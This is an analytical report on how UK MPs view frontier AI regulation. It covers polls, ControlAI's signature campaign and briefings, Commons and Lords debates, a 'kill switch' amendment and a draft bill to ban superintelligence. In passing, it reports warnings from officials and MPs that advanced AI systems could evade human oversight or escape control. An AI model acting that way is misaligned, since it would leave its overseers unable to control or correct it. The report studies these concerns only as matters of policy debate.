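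The change in party mix alone would have made almost no difference to the result on AI regulators. In 2023, 7% of Conservative MPs and 6% of Labour MPs were confident. Applying those figures to the new House still gives about 6%, assuming MPs from the smaller parties answered similarly. If a later survey used the same wording and found that 30% were confident, something other than the number of seats each party held would have to explain the rise. One possibility is that Labour MPs were judging a Conservative government's plan in 2023 but had their own government to defend after the election. The creation of the AI Safety Institute could also have raised confidence, even though it is not a regulator.

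Even this rough adjustment is impossible for the other questions, because neither Appraise's published results nor the press coverage gives party figures for them. The 60% who put safety first can reasonably be compared with a later answer to an identical question, but only as descriptions of two different Houses of Commons, not as evidence that MPs changed their opinions. The 2023 results contain nothing comparable to questions about extinction or binding law.

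A comparison limited to MPs who sat both before and after the 2024 election would be fairer, but it would need larger samples. In the January 2025 survey for Civic Future, YouGov reached 72 MPs first elected in 2024 and only 36 who had been re-elected. The margin of error for a group of 36 is about 15 points, and Appraise never published matching 2023 figures for the same members.

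## Surveys on extinction warnings, binding law and the AI Security Institute

Web searches in December 2026 found no survey since the 2024 election by an advocacy group that asked MPs whether they knew of the extinction warnings, supported binding law on frontier AI or trusted the AI Security Institute. The searches did not cover the polling companies' archives or every likely sponsor, so a published survey may exist. A group may also have kept a survey private, as British Polling Council rules allow. This report therefore has no survey figures on these three subjects for the House as a whole or for any party.

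The most obvious sponsor would be ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. It has already paid YouGov to ask the public about several of these matters. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) come from an online survey of 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. They can't tell us how MPs would answer, but they show how far support for AI regulation can depend on exactly what a pollster asks, which would matter just as much in a survey of MPs.

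### Awareness of the extinction warnings

ControlAI states on its website that most lawmakers "have never heard about superintelligent AI or its risks". Its founder, Andrea Miotti, said much the same in December 2025, in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Neither statement gives a percentage, and the website's refers to lawmakers in general, in a passage that also mentions briefings in the United States, Canada and Germany.

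The claim may rest on ControlAI's own meetings. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first briefings, 42% of them (about 59) with MPs. That is a fair number, but these MPs had all agreed to a meeting and may have known more or less about AI than colleagues who had not agreed to one. The claim may also be out of date, since the prime minister warned in November 2026 that AI could outpace human control.

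Knowing about superintelligence is also different from knowing about the 2023 extinction statement. An MP might remember that Geoffrey Hinton fears human extinction without recognising the word "superintelligence", or might know the word but not that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

Awareness is hard to measure with a yes-or-no question. An MP who is asked "Were you aware that leading AI scientists and company heads have warned of human extinction?" learns about the warning from the question, and may not want to admit missing it. The result would probably overstate awareness. An open question, such as "What risks, if any, have leading AI scientists warned about?", avoids this problem and costs only £75 more on YouGov's omnibus. However, it may understate awareness, because an MP who has heard the warning may not think of it while answering.

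Neither question would measure whether MPs believe the warning. Some MPs may know who signed the extinction statement and agree with Appraise that it was hype. A campaign group could not accurately report high awareness as high concern, and low awareness would not mean that MPs had considered the risk and dismissed it.

### Support for binding law

In ControlAI's poll of the public, 87% supported a safety regime for AI development, 71% supported licensing and 60% supported prohibiting AI smarter than humans. The same people answered all three questions, so at least 27% supported a safety regime but not the ban. Nobody knows whether MPs would divide in the same way, but a survey that covered only "binding regulation" would not distinguish MPs who supported a ban from those who only wanted companies to publish their safety tests.

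ControlAI reports that 73% of the poll's respondents favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", while 60% favoured prohibiting AI smarter than humans. The word "quick" may explain much of the difference, since a person who wants development to slow down can agree with the first proposal and reject the second. ControlAI campaigns for prohibition, so the 60% is the better measure of public support for its main demand.

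According to the summary, respondents also preferred "a government-supervised framework designed to prevent potential dangers" to "the current unregulated approach". ControlAI does not give the full question there, but if the questionnaire used similar words, they favoured regulation in two ways. They gave the new framework's purpose without mentioning its costs, and they described the present system as unregulated, which ministers dispute. Members of the public might not notice this, but an MP who had heard ministers defend the present system probably would, and might refuse to choose.

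Campaigners want different laws. PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* calls for an international agreement to pause the development of frontier systems until there is a clear consensus that developers can build them safely. It responds to Liz Kendall, who had said as technology secretary that a pause would leave other nations to exploit AI "to their advantage and our disadvantage". PauseAI answered that it was not asking Britain to stop alone. This matters for surveys because the question "Would you support a pause in frontier AI development?" does not say who would pause. An MP who shared Kendall's worry could oppose a British pause and support an international one, and neither answer would show whether that MP wanted the domestic law that Labour promised.

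If a pollster quoted the promise to Labour MPs and said it came from their own manifesto, most would presumably stand by it to avoid disowning the manifesto. It would be more useful to ask whether they wanted a bill in the next session, and which other bill they would delay to make room for it.

The order of questions could also affect MPs' answers. A campaign group might start with the extinction warning, go on to binding law and finish with the institute. MPs would then answer the question about law just after reading that eminent scientists fear for human survival. Asking about the law first would remove that influence at no extra cost.

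Pollsters often test the effect of a preamble by showing it to a random half of the sample. This works well with 2,000 members of the public, but 100 MPs would make two groups of 50, and the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 20 points. The test could easily miss a preamble that raised support by 10 or 15 points. Readers of an MP survey therefore have to judge the wording themselves, and they need the whole questionnaire to do so.

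### Trust in the AI Security Institute

Whether MPs think the AI Security Institute's staff are good at their work is a separate question from whether they think it should be able to compel companies to cooperate. An MP who admires the institute might still oppose legal powers, because companies have shared models voluntarily and compulsion could make them more guarded. Another might doubt its expertise but still want it to have powers, believing that inspectors who depend on a company's goodwill cannot be truly independent.

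ControlAI's poll of the public found 82% support for mandatory testing of advanced models by the AI Security Institute and 74% for making the institute a regulator. Neither result measures trust in the institute's competence. The two proposals also differ, because the institute could run compulsory tests while a minister or another regulator decided what happens when a model fails. Appraise's 2023 question about existing regulators cannot serve as a baseline because it did not cover the institute.

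The poll also took place a month before the government renamed the institute and ruled out work on bias. A new survey would need to describe its current work. Otherwise, some MPs might say they trust the institute while wrongly believing that it checks hiring software for discrimination.

The meaning of Labour MPs' answers would depend on when they were surveyed. In early 2025, a Labour MP who wanted the institute to become a statutory body was agreeing with ministers. After Clark avoided the question of statutory powers that July, a Labour MP who favoured them was going further than the government had been willing to go in public, so the same answer would be stronger evidence of backbench pressure.

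Many MPs might have no opinion of the AI Security Institute. In Civic Future's *MP polling* (2025), YouGov asked MPs whether newly elected members received enough training and preparation for their role. Although every MP was once newly elected, 14% answered "don't know". The share would probably be at least as high for a question about the competence of a technical body that most MPs have never dealt with. A survey without a "don't know" option would force those MPs to guess or skip the question, and a press release that excluded "don't know" answers from its percentages would make opinion look firmer than it was.

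Party differences in trust would be hard to establish with a sample of that size. On training, 21% of Conservative MPs and 8% of Labour MPs answered "don't know", but so few Conservatives took part that chance could explain the gap.

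## Signed statements and records of private briefings

Without survey figures, ControlAI's lobbying provides the best evidence of what parliamentarians know about the extinction warnings and whether they want binding law. Since late 2024, its staff have met parliamentarians in private, explained why they fear superintelligence and asked them to sign a short statement. ControlAI has written two accounts of the meetings and publishes the signatories' names. It has an interest in reporting success, but anyone can check the names.

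### The statement's three claims

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of leading AI companies have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It contrasts specialised AI, which boosts growth and public services, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". It claims that the UK can have the benefits and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

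The sentence about extinction is only a report of what others said in 2023, so an MP can sign without thinking extinction likely. The sentence about security is a stronger commitment, because it describes harm that superintelligent AI "would" do, not harm it might do. The call for regulation includes no particular duties, and Labour MPs had already stood on a manifesto with much the same promise. The statement contains no call for a ban on superintelligence, which is ControlAI's main aim.

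Descriptions of the campaign often go further than the statement itself. When Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister, became the 90th signatory, ControlAI (2025) announced that he was acknowledging "the extinction threat posed by AI". *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as such a threat, which the statement does not request. A signature alone doesn't show that someone holds these stronger views, though some signatories do and have said so in public.

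### From no signatures to 125

According to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, the campaign started with no signatures or contacts in Parliament in December 2024. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". According to ControlAI's second account of its briefings, the first few supporters were the hardest to win over because they felt they were taking a bigger risk than those who came later.

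By mid-May 2025, about a third of the 70 or so people briefed had signed, which would be roughly 25. ControlAI announced 85 supporters in early November and 90 on 11 November. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported more than 100 in December. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, by the group's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), put the total at more than 110 by the end of January 2026. It reached 125 by 5 May, and ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still listed "over 125" in August 2026.

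ControlAI's campaign gained signatures more slowly over time, with about eight a month between mid-November and the end of January, about five a month from then until May, and apparently very few over the summer. ControlAI wrote early in 2026 that its message was spreading "faster and faster", which may be true of debates and press coverage. The campaign may have already reached the most receptive parliamentarians. ControlAI may also have moved on to other demands, since in September it published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers supporting a bill to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

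Of the 125 signatories counted on 5 May, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Devolved members cannot vote on a UK frontier AI bill. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments on 7 May, so some of the 25 signatories from the outgoing ones may no longer hold office.

The forum post describes the 93 parliamentarians as almost equally split between the Commons and the Lords, which means about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. In mid-May, ControlAI's website named slightly fewer MPs and peers, with 44 of each (one MP was listed twice), along with 32 members of devolved legislatures. The website does not give parties, so the table uses the parties the 44 MPs stood for in 2024.

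| Party | MPs who signed | MPs elected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Northern Irish parties | 2 | 18 | 11% |

The campaign is cross-party, as ControlAI says, but only four of the 193 MPs from the two largest opposition parties had signed, compared with 13 of the 17 from the Scottish National Party, the Greens and Plaid Cymru. The government would care most about the 25 Labour signatories, who are too few to threaten its majority.

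At least 46 MPs publicly support what the statement says, but that figure is not an estimate of how many agree with it. Ministers could hardly sign a text reminding their own government of an unkept promise. Other MPs may agree but never sign campaign statements, or may have missed the email. ControlAI publishes no list of MPs who refused, so it is unclear how many of the other 600 or so oppose the statement, silently support it or have never thought about the subject.

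### Inside the briefings

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, wrote both accounts of the meetings. The first, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers late 2024 to mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the people she briefed were MPs, about as many were peers, and slightly fewer came from the devolved legislatures. Eight further meetings were with staff only. The second account runs to February 2026 and includes the earlier meetings. Of its 140 first briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff alone. Peers accounted for 35% and devolved members for 22%, and the rest were with MPs or their offices.

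Neither account gives the number of parliamentarians who already knew of the extinction warnings. Miotti writes that ControlAI "often" meets lawmakers who had never heard of the risks, and García Martínez recalls that some were surprised, even uncomfortable, to see who had signed the 2023 statement. García Martínez also estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only "somewhat familiar" with AI, mostly through occasional use of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting a speech. That figure is about AI in general, and someone who rarely uses a chatbot may still have read about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. ControlAI could have measured awareness of the warnings in this group by asking everyone the same question at the start of each meeting and publishing the tally.

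The list of signatories to the 2023 statement was her most useful document. She expected that if she simply asserted that AI could cause extinction, she would have to prove it herself, and she felt she lacked the authority. So she handed over the list and explained who Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were. Parliamentarians read down it, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates had signed. She waited until after this to explain how developers train AI systems and why they struggle to predict what those systems will do.

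She also found that parliamentarians responded well to press cuttings and to comparisons with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. ControlAI's YouGov poll of the public was "generally well received". Parliamentarians wanted arguments they could repeat to constituents, and one of her standard lines was that AI is "grown, not built". These are her own judgements as a practitioner. She did not compare groups that heard different pitches, and she mentions no independent interviews with the people she met.

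Some parliamentarians objected that technology bosses exaggerate the power of AI to attract investment. García Martínez replied that scientists and former employees with no such motive had issued the same warnings. Other people were unimpressed by the AI they had used, including a staffer who thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop a dangerous project. Others doubted that a state unable to remove suicide videos from the internet could control something more powerful. In the second account, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do about the problem, and García Martínez began raising practical steps earlier in her meetings.

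None of the objections in the first account concerns the cost of regulation or lost investment, although these are among ministers' strongest reasons for holding back. People with these worries may have declined the meeting or kept quiet. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are usually too polite to call a briefing a waste of time, so she gives more weight to signatures and introductions than to compliments.

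She noticed little difference between parties. It mattered more to a meeting whether the member had a background in computer science, an interest in problems that countries must solve together, such as climate change, or a child working in technology. If she is right, the party gaps in the table may have more to do with the consequences of signing for members of each party than with their beliefs. But she met people one at a time and without a fixed questionnaire, so she could easily have missed a modest party difference.

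### The 48.5% signing rate

García Martínez reported in May 2025 that one in three of the lawmakers she had met signed the statement. A year later, lgonza and a co-author gave a rate of about 48.5%. They counted only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting, and excluded anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting began. These exclusions are a sensible way to isolate the effect of a briefing, but they published neither the number of politicians who signed nor the total they counted.

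If the rate applies to all of the roughly 160 meetings mentioned in the post, about 78 people signed after a briefing and the remaining 47 or so signed some other way. The post attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from the public, so recommendations from colleagues and ControlAI's own emails probably explain many of the rest. These figures are rough because some of the 160 meetings may have been second visits.

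The rate probably rose partly because signing became easier. ControlAI says that after 40 or 50 people had signed, supporters introduced it to colleagues, and MPs joined more readily when they saw trusted colleagues involved. An MP who signs for that reason has still taken a public position, but the signature is weaker evidence that the arguments persuaded them.

The 48.5% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole Commons, where it would imply 315 signatories, almost seven times as many as have signed. The people in the meetings were an unusual group. García Martínez first approached parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI, then emailed others without an introduction, and tried to end each meeting by asking for a colleague who might be interested. Those who considered the subject absurd could ignore the emails. About 59 of the first briefings were with MPs or their offices,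 so ControlAI had briefed at most 9% of the House by February 2026.

Selection also occurred during the briefings. Two ControlAI staff were usually present, and the MP had just spent up to 45 minutes hearing one side of the argument. Some people find it hard to refuse a polite request in that position. Other MPs may have agreed with everything they heard but declined to sign because they were ministers or wanted to be. The signing rate therefore probably overstates the share of MPs who would sign if ControlAI briefed the whole House, but it could understate private agreement among those it did brief.

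### The comparison with eight other campaigns

The forum post compares ControlAI's record with those of eight other British campaigns, concludes that ControlAI is among the fastest and most efficient, and recommends giving it more money. The authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors disclose these ties as a potential conflict of interest and invite criticism.

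Two of the eight campaigns are poor comparisons, because one recruited local councillors and the other collected pledges from voters. Three more involved joining a caucus, joining parliamentary groups or signing letters to a newspaper. The closest comparisons are the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, Zero Hour, which wants a climate and nature bill, and the Big Ask, which won Britain's Climate Change Act. The first two columns below use the authors' figures, and the others are calculated from them by division.

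| Campaign and launch year | Supporters | Duration | Supporters per year | MPs per year | Supporters per year for each parliamentary staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 94 | 35 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask, 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |

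ControlAI's recruitment rate depends heavily on counting peers and devolved members. It recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. The comparison with Zero Hour may favour ControlAI, because Zero Hour's average covers a much longer period and campaigns often slow down once they have signed up their natural supporters. The post also claims that ControlAI won more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour. This is true if Zero Hour had two people working on Parliament but not if it had one, and the post's estimate is "~1-2".

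The claim that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians is also miscalculated. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the combined membership of the Commons and Lords, but 32 of the 125 signatories sat in neither house. Counting only Westminster members gives 6.6%.

The paper's central argument is that ControlAI started with none of the advantages that helped the others, such as insider founders, famous supporters or favourable public opinion. ControlAI did start without contacts, but its own poll, weeks into the campaign, found strong public support for AI regulation, and García Martínez used the results in her meetings. Famous scientists had already signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the governing party had promised a law. The paper rates ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, though asking a government to keep its promise is surely easier than asking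 MPs to back a detailed bill.

Their more modest conclusion is sound. A team of about three people, starting from nothing, persuaded dozens of MPs and peers to sign a text that insiders had said nobody would sign. The authors acknowledge that signatures are not policy, and that they cannot know how many signatories would have reached similar views without a briefing. Their comparison with the Big Ask shows how far the campaign has to go. The Big Ask got 64% of MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which takes little commitment, and its bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after launch. ControlAI had signatures from about 7% of MPs after 16 months, and the King's Speech that May contained no AI bill.

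### Signatures compared with survey answers

An anonymous survey answer takes an MP about a minute, while a signature puts the MP's name and photograph on a campaign website, where party managers, journalists and constituents can find it. The political risk is greatest for Labour MPs. When the number of signatories passed 100, the technology department insisted that AI was already regulated, so a Labour signatory was publicly at odds with their own party's government. Green MPs did not face this conflict, and peers have no constituents to answer to. Signing can also benefit an MP, especially one whose constituents have been writing in about AI.

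An MP risks more by signing a statement than by answering a survey, so a signature is better evidence of what the MP will defend in public. It is weaker evidence of how many MPs agree, because the campaign wrote the text, chose whom to approach and recorded only those who said yes. Pressure from colleagues, constituents and the campaigners they meet can lead MPs to sign without much conviction, while party discipline keeps others from signing. A survey removes most of that pressure and lets opponents register their view. But a careless "support" is as easy to give as a considered one, and the results depend on who chooses to respond.

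The statement also combines separate claims, so an MP who wanted binding regulation but thought the sentence on superintelligence alarmist had to accept both or not sign. A survey could ask about each claim separately.

If a survey found that half of MPs supported binding regulation of frontier AI, that would be about 325 MPs, compared with 46 signatories. The other 280 or so would include MPs whom ControlAI never reached, MPs who agreed but feared their whips, and MPs who answered the survey without much thought. A pollster could begin to separate these groups by asking supporters whether they would say the same thing in public.

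The list of signatories could also help to check a survey's sample. A representative sample of 100 MPs should contain about seven signatories. The pollster knows who took part, so it could compare the names and publish only the total to protect individual answers. If the sample included 15 signatories, it would almost certainly contain too many MPs who were already worried about AI.

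## What MPs have done in Parliament

MPs' speeches and proposed amendments are public, so the parliamentary record is a useful check on anonymous surveys and campaign lists. Between December 2025 and December 2026, MPs and peers debated AI safety, proposed emergency powers over AI, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and wrote to the prime minister in support of it. Almost all of them volunteered, and most MPs took no part.

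Some MPs wanted to regulate frontier AI, which means letting companies build more capable systems as long as they meet legal duties, such as testing a model before release. Others wanted to ban superintelligence, which means making it a crime to build such a system. Labour's manifesto promised only regulation. Lord Holmes's private member's bill, which had its first reading in March 2025 (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, 2025), also proposed regulation.

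### The debate of 10 December 2025

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened a 90-minute debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the Commons. MPs cannot vote on the subject of a debate there, so they ended by agreeing that the House "has considered AI safety", which did not commit anyone to act.

Twenty MPs spoke, not counting the chair, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record. Ten were Labour, four were independents and three were Liberal Democrats. The Conservatives, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and Plaid Cymru had one speaker each. Four of the twenty only interrupted other MPs' speeches. The table sorts the rest, apart from the minister, by what they asked for.

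| Main request | MPs who made a speech |
|---|---|
| An AI bill | Iqbal Mohamed (independent), Anneliese Dodds (Labour), Shockat Adam (independent), Victoria Collins (Liberal Democrat) |
| A global prohibition on superintelligence | Ben Lake (Plaid Cymru) |
| Regulation or safeguards, without asking for an AI bill | Sarah Russell, Luke Charters, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Mark Sewards and Emily Darlington (Labour), Ayoub Khan (independent) |
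| Rules on how people use AI, not on the technology | Martin Wrigley (Liberal Democrat) |
| A clear government plan, but not the EU's approach | Ben Spencer (Conservative) |
| Help with other problems, such as scams and authors' rights | Jim Shannon (DUP), Chris Evans (Labour) |

Mohamed was the only speaker to use the word "extinction". He read out the central sentence of the 2023 statement and quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Lake spoke almost entirely about advanced systems escaping human control, and Russell, Khan and Duncan-Jordan mentioned it briefly. Most of the others talked about chatbots that give dangerous health advice, deepfakes, fraud, schools or copyright, so attendance at this debate is a poor measure of how many MPs worry about superintelligence.

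The four MPs who asked for an AI bill may not have wanted the same one. Collins, her party's technology spokeswoman, had mostly discussed chatbots, fake images and fraud before she asked when the bill would come. Dodds, a former minister, made the request closest to the manifesto promise. She asked whether the bill would require companies to evaluate frontier models in advance and be open about safety, and said she did not entirely accept the government's view that companies were keeping to international agreements. She was the only Labour MP in the debate to ask ministers to commit to a bill.

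Wrigley compared regulating AI to regulating the wheel instead of the car, which is close to the ministers' argument for regulating how AI is used. Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, accused the government of repeatedly putting off its promise and said the uncertainty was bad for investment, but he didn't ask ministers to keep it. He also thought it naive to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI. That objection applies more to Lake's global prohibition than to duties on companies in Britain.

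Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government did "not speculate on legislation". He said he would keep Parliament informed about the timing of any consultation, and repeated that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. A week earlier, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he had said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

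About 630 MPs did not speak. Some may have agreed with Mohamed, some may have thought the subject far-fetched, and many probably had other commitments that Wednesday afternoon. Ministers in other departments would not normally speak, and most backbenchers who attended got three minutes each. No Conservative backbencher spoke, but that is weak evidence of Conservative opposition, because an opponent of regulation had little reason to attend a debate that could not change the law.

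### Lord Fairfax's debate, January 2026

On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened a debate on the risks of AI in Grand Committee, where peers meet outside the main Lords chamber. In his speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), he thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare and cited a recent warning by the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human oversight.

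Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to seek an international agreement prohibiting it. All three requests go further than ControlAI's campaign statement, which calls only for binding regulation. They represent only his own position, so they are not evidence of what MPs thought.

When superintelligence came up in the Lords again on 3 February, Lord Leong answered for the government. He listed the international bodies through which Britain works on AI, including the G7, G20 and United Nations, and said that ministers were "championing international safety standards" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This fell short of what Fairfax had requested, because international standards could govern how companies develop powerful AI without prohibiting any of it.

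### The "kill switch" amendment of March 2026

Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, did not speak in the December debate, but he has become the most active backbencher on superintelligence. In a LabourList article for Labour members and supporters that month, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he quoted the manifesto promise of binding regulation, blamed the delay on "competing priorities" and called for rules that would steer companies away from uncontrollable superintelligence. Labour had never explicitly promised such rules, but Sobel treated its commitment to regulate as a reason to stop one line of development.

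In March 2026 Sobel proposed a new clause, NC12, for the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have given ministers emergency powers over data centres and AI models. Campaigners called it a kill switch. In ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel argues that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts".

A power to shut systems down in an emergency would let ministers step in only when something had gone badly wrong. Companies could keep building more capable models without a licence or a compulsory test. An MP who thought a ban excessive or opposed routine inspections could therefore still support it.

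The Commons does not seem to have added the clause to the bill. In an article written after Burnham's government took office, Sobel still argued for it and asked the House of Lords to take it forward in the autumn. The government's October proposal to strengthen the same bill partly met his request, since it would protect hospitals and power stations from AI, but it would not provide a way to switch off the AI.

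### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel introduced his own bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI had drafted the text with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. An MP needs only a title to introduce a bill this way, so the best guide to Sobel's intentions is the full draft that ControlAI had published by May, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The final wording may differ.

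The draft bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because of its ability to overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The ban might therefore cover a narrow system that could disable the armed forces, but it would not cover one that outperformed every scientist and lacked such abilities. This definition makes the ban easier to defend politically, since hardly any MP would want a company to build a machine that could defeat the British state. It also makes support for the bill weak evidence that an MP expects AI to surpass people at everything.

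Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would have to confiscate the relevant models, code and hardware. It would be no defence that the work was meant to produce benefits or followed a voluntary safety code.

Since waiting until superintelligence exists would defeat the purpose, much of the draft is about earlier steps towards it, which ControlAI calls precursors.

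| Precursor | What the home secretary would have to include | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | The largest providers would have to keep a register of their customers and report how much each one uses |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers would have to take set precautions to avoid material improvements |
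| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Pursuing it intentionally would be a crime, with the same maximum penalties as building superintelligence |

These restrictions would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligent system. The AI Security Institute's tests show frontier models improving quickly at cyber tasks. Under the draft, a developer whose work led to a material improvement in independent hacking would be presumed to have created a substantial risk, though prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer had ignored or accepted that risk unreasonably. Developers would also have to filter material likely to teach the restricted skills out of their training data.

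The clause on automated research could have an even more immediate effect. In November the institute told the prime minister that AI companies were "now using AI to build their next models" (Self, 2026, *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’*). The draft would make this illegal where AI systems shaped the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person had approved those before each stage. A company would probably be safe if its researchers only used AI to write code to their own design, but might not be if it let AI agents choose and run experiments.

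Inspectors could demand access to models and test them without the company watching. The home secretary could also give emergency directions for up to six months at a time, even to a company that had broken no law, a power similar in purpose to the March amendment. So although the draft is a ban, it also contains a good deal of frontier regulation. An MP who wanted only compulsory testing might not want the prohibition and life sentences that come with it in the bill.

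The draft would not cover work done wholly abroad. Google DeepMind's London researchers would have to obey it, but an American company could train the same model in California without committing an offence. For this reason, ControlAI presents the domestic ban as a first step, and the draft would require ministers to seek a worldwide one. If other countries refused, Britain might lose research and investment without preventing superintelligence. Supporters could reply that Britain would find it hard to ask others to accept a ban it had not accepted itself.

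The bill has very little chance of becoming law. Its second reading, the first full debate on its principle, was due on Friday 13 November. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule queue behind those of MPs who won places in an annual ballot, and if time runs out before a bill is debated, a single MP can block its progress by objecting. Private member's bills of any kind very rarely succeed (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). On the day Sobel introduced his bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks.

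### The September letter

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement, starting with a "coalition of the willing". Stan reported in The Next Web that the signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. They included 15 former ministers, the senior Labour MP John McDonnell and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

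The letter is stronger evidence than ControlAI's older statement in one respect, because its signatories backed a specific bill to ban superintelligence and the earlier signatories had not. But they made up only about 5% of the two houses' combined membership, and the headline total does not separate MPs from peers. Signatories also may not have read the bill's 42 clauses, and could have signed to support its general aim or to put pressure on ministers, expecting it to fail.

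Zac Goldsmith, who signed the letter, had already signed ControlAI's statement, as had Sobel. ControlAI had also helped with Fairfax's speech, publicised the March amendment, drafted the bill and published the letter. Its staff were in the public gallery for the December debate, although Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare. Campaigners often supply MPs with research and drafting, so this is not improper. But because ControlAI was involved in nearly all of them, the debates, amendment, bill and letter should not be counted as five separate signs of rising concern.

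### Select committees and the choice of regulator

Select committees depend less on campaigners, since their members choose their own inquiries and question witnesses from all sides. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had questioned Narayan in February, reported in September. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The report criticised the AI Security Institute's lack of statutory powers. Although the committee had a Labour majority, it was asking for more than the voluntary arrangement ministers had been defending.

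The criticism leaves open who should hold such powers. If Parliament gave them to the institute, the people who understood the tests could also act on the results, but the government would need to make sure the institute was not lenient with firms whose cooperation its researchers valued. A separate regulator would reduce that risk, but it would need either its own experts, who are scarce and expensive, or the institute's help.

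MPs who want more oversight have differed on how to provide it. In the December debate, Adam asked for a stronger statutory remit for the institute, as well as independent oversight. Collins wanted a new AI safety agency, which she said could have its headquarters in the UK.

Committee members are also a poor sample of the Commons, because they have spent months on subjects that most MPs meet only occasionally. Their reports are often compromises that hide individual views. A unanimous report from a committee of eleven is good evidence of what informed members of several parties can accept, but much weaker evidence of the views of the hundreds of Labour backbenchers who have never attended a hearing on AI.

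### What ministers were saying by December 2026

Narayan's tone changed over the autumn. At Labour's conference in late September, a journalist asked him about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026), he replied that people had to take such warnings from inside the laboratories seriously, and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". But he was more concerned about cyber-attacks and biological and chemical dangers, and said the steps needed to make AI an existential question were "quite significant and severe". A few days later he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says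 AI Minister* (2026).

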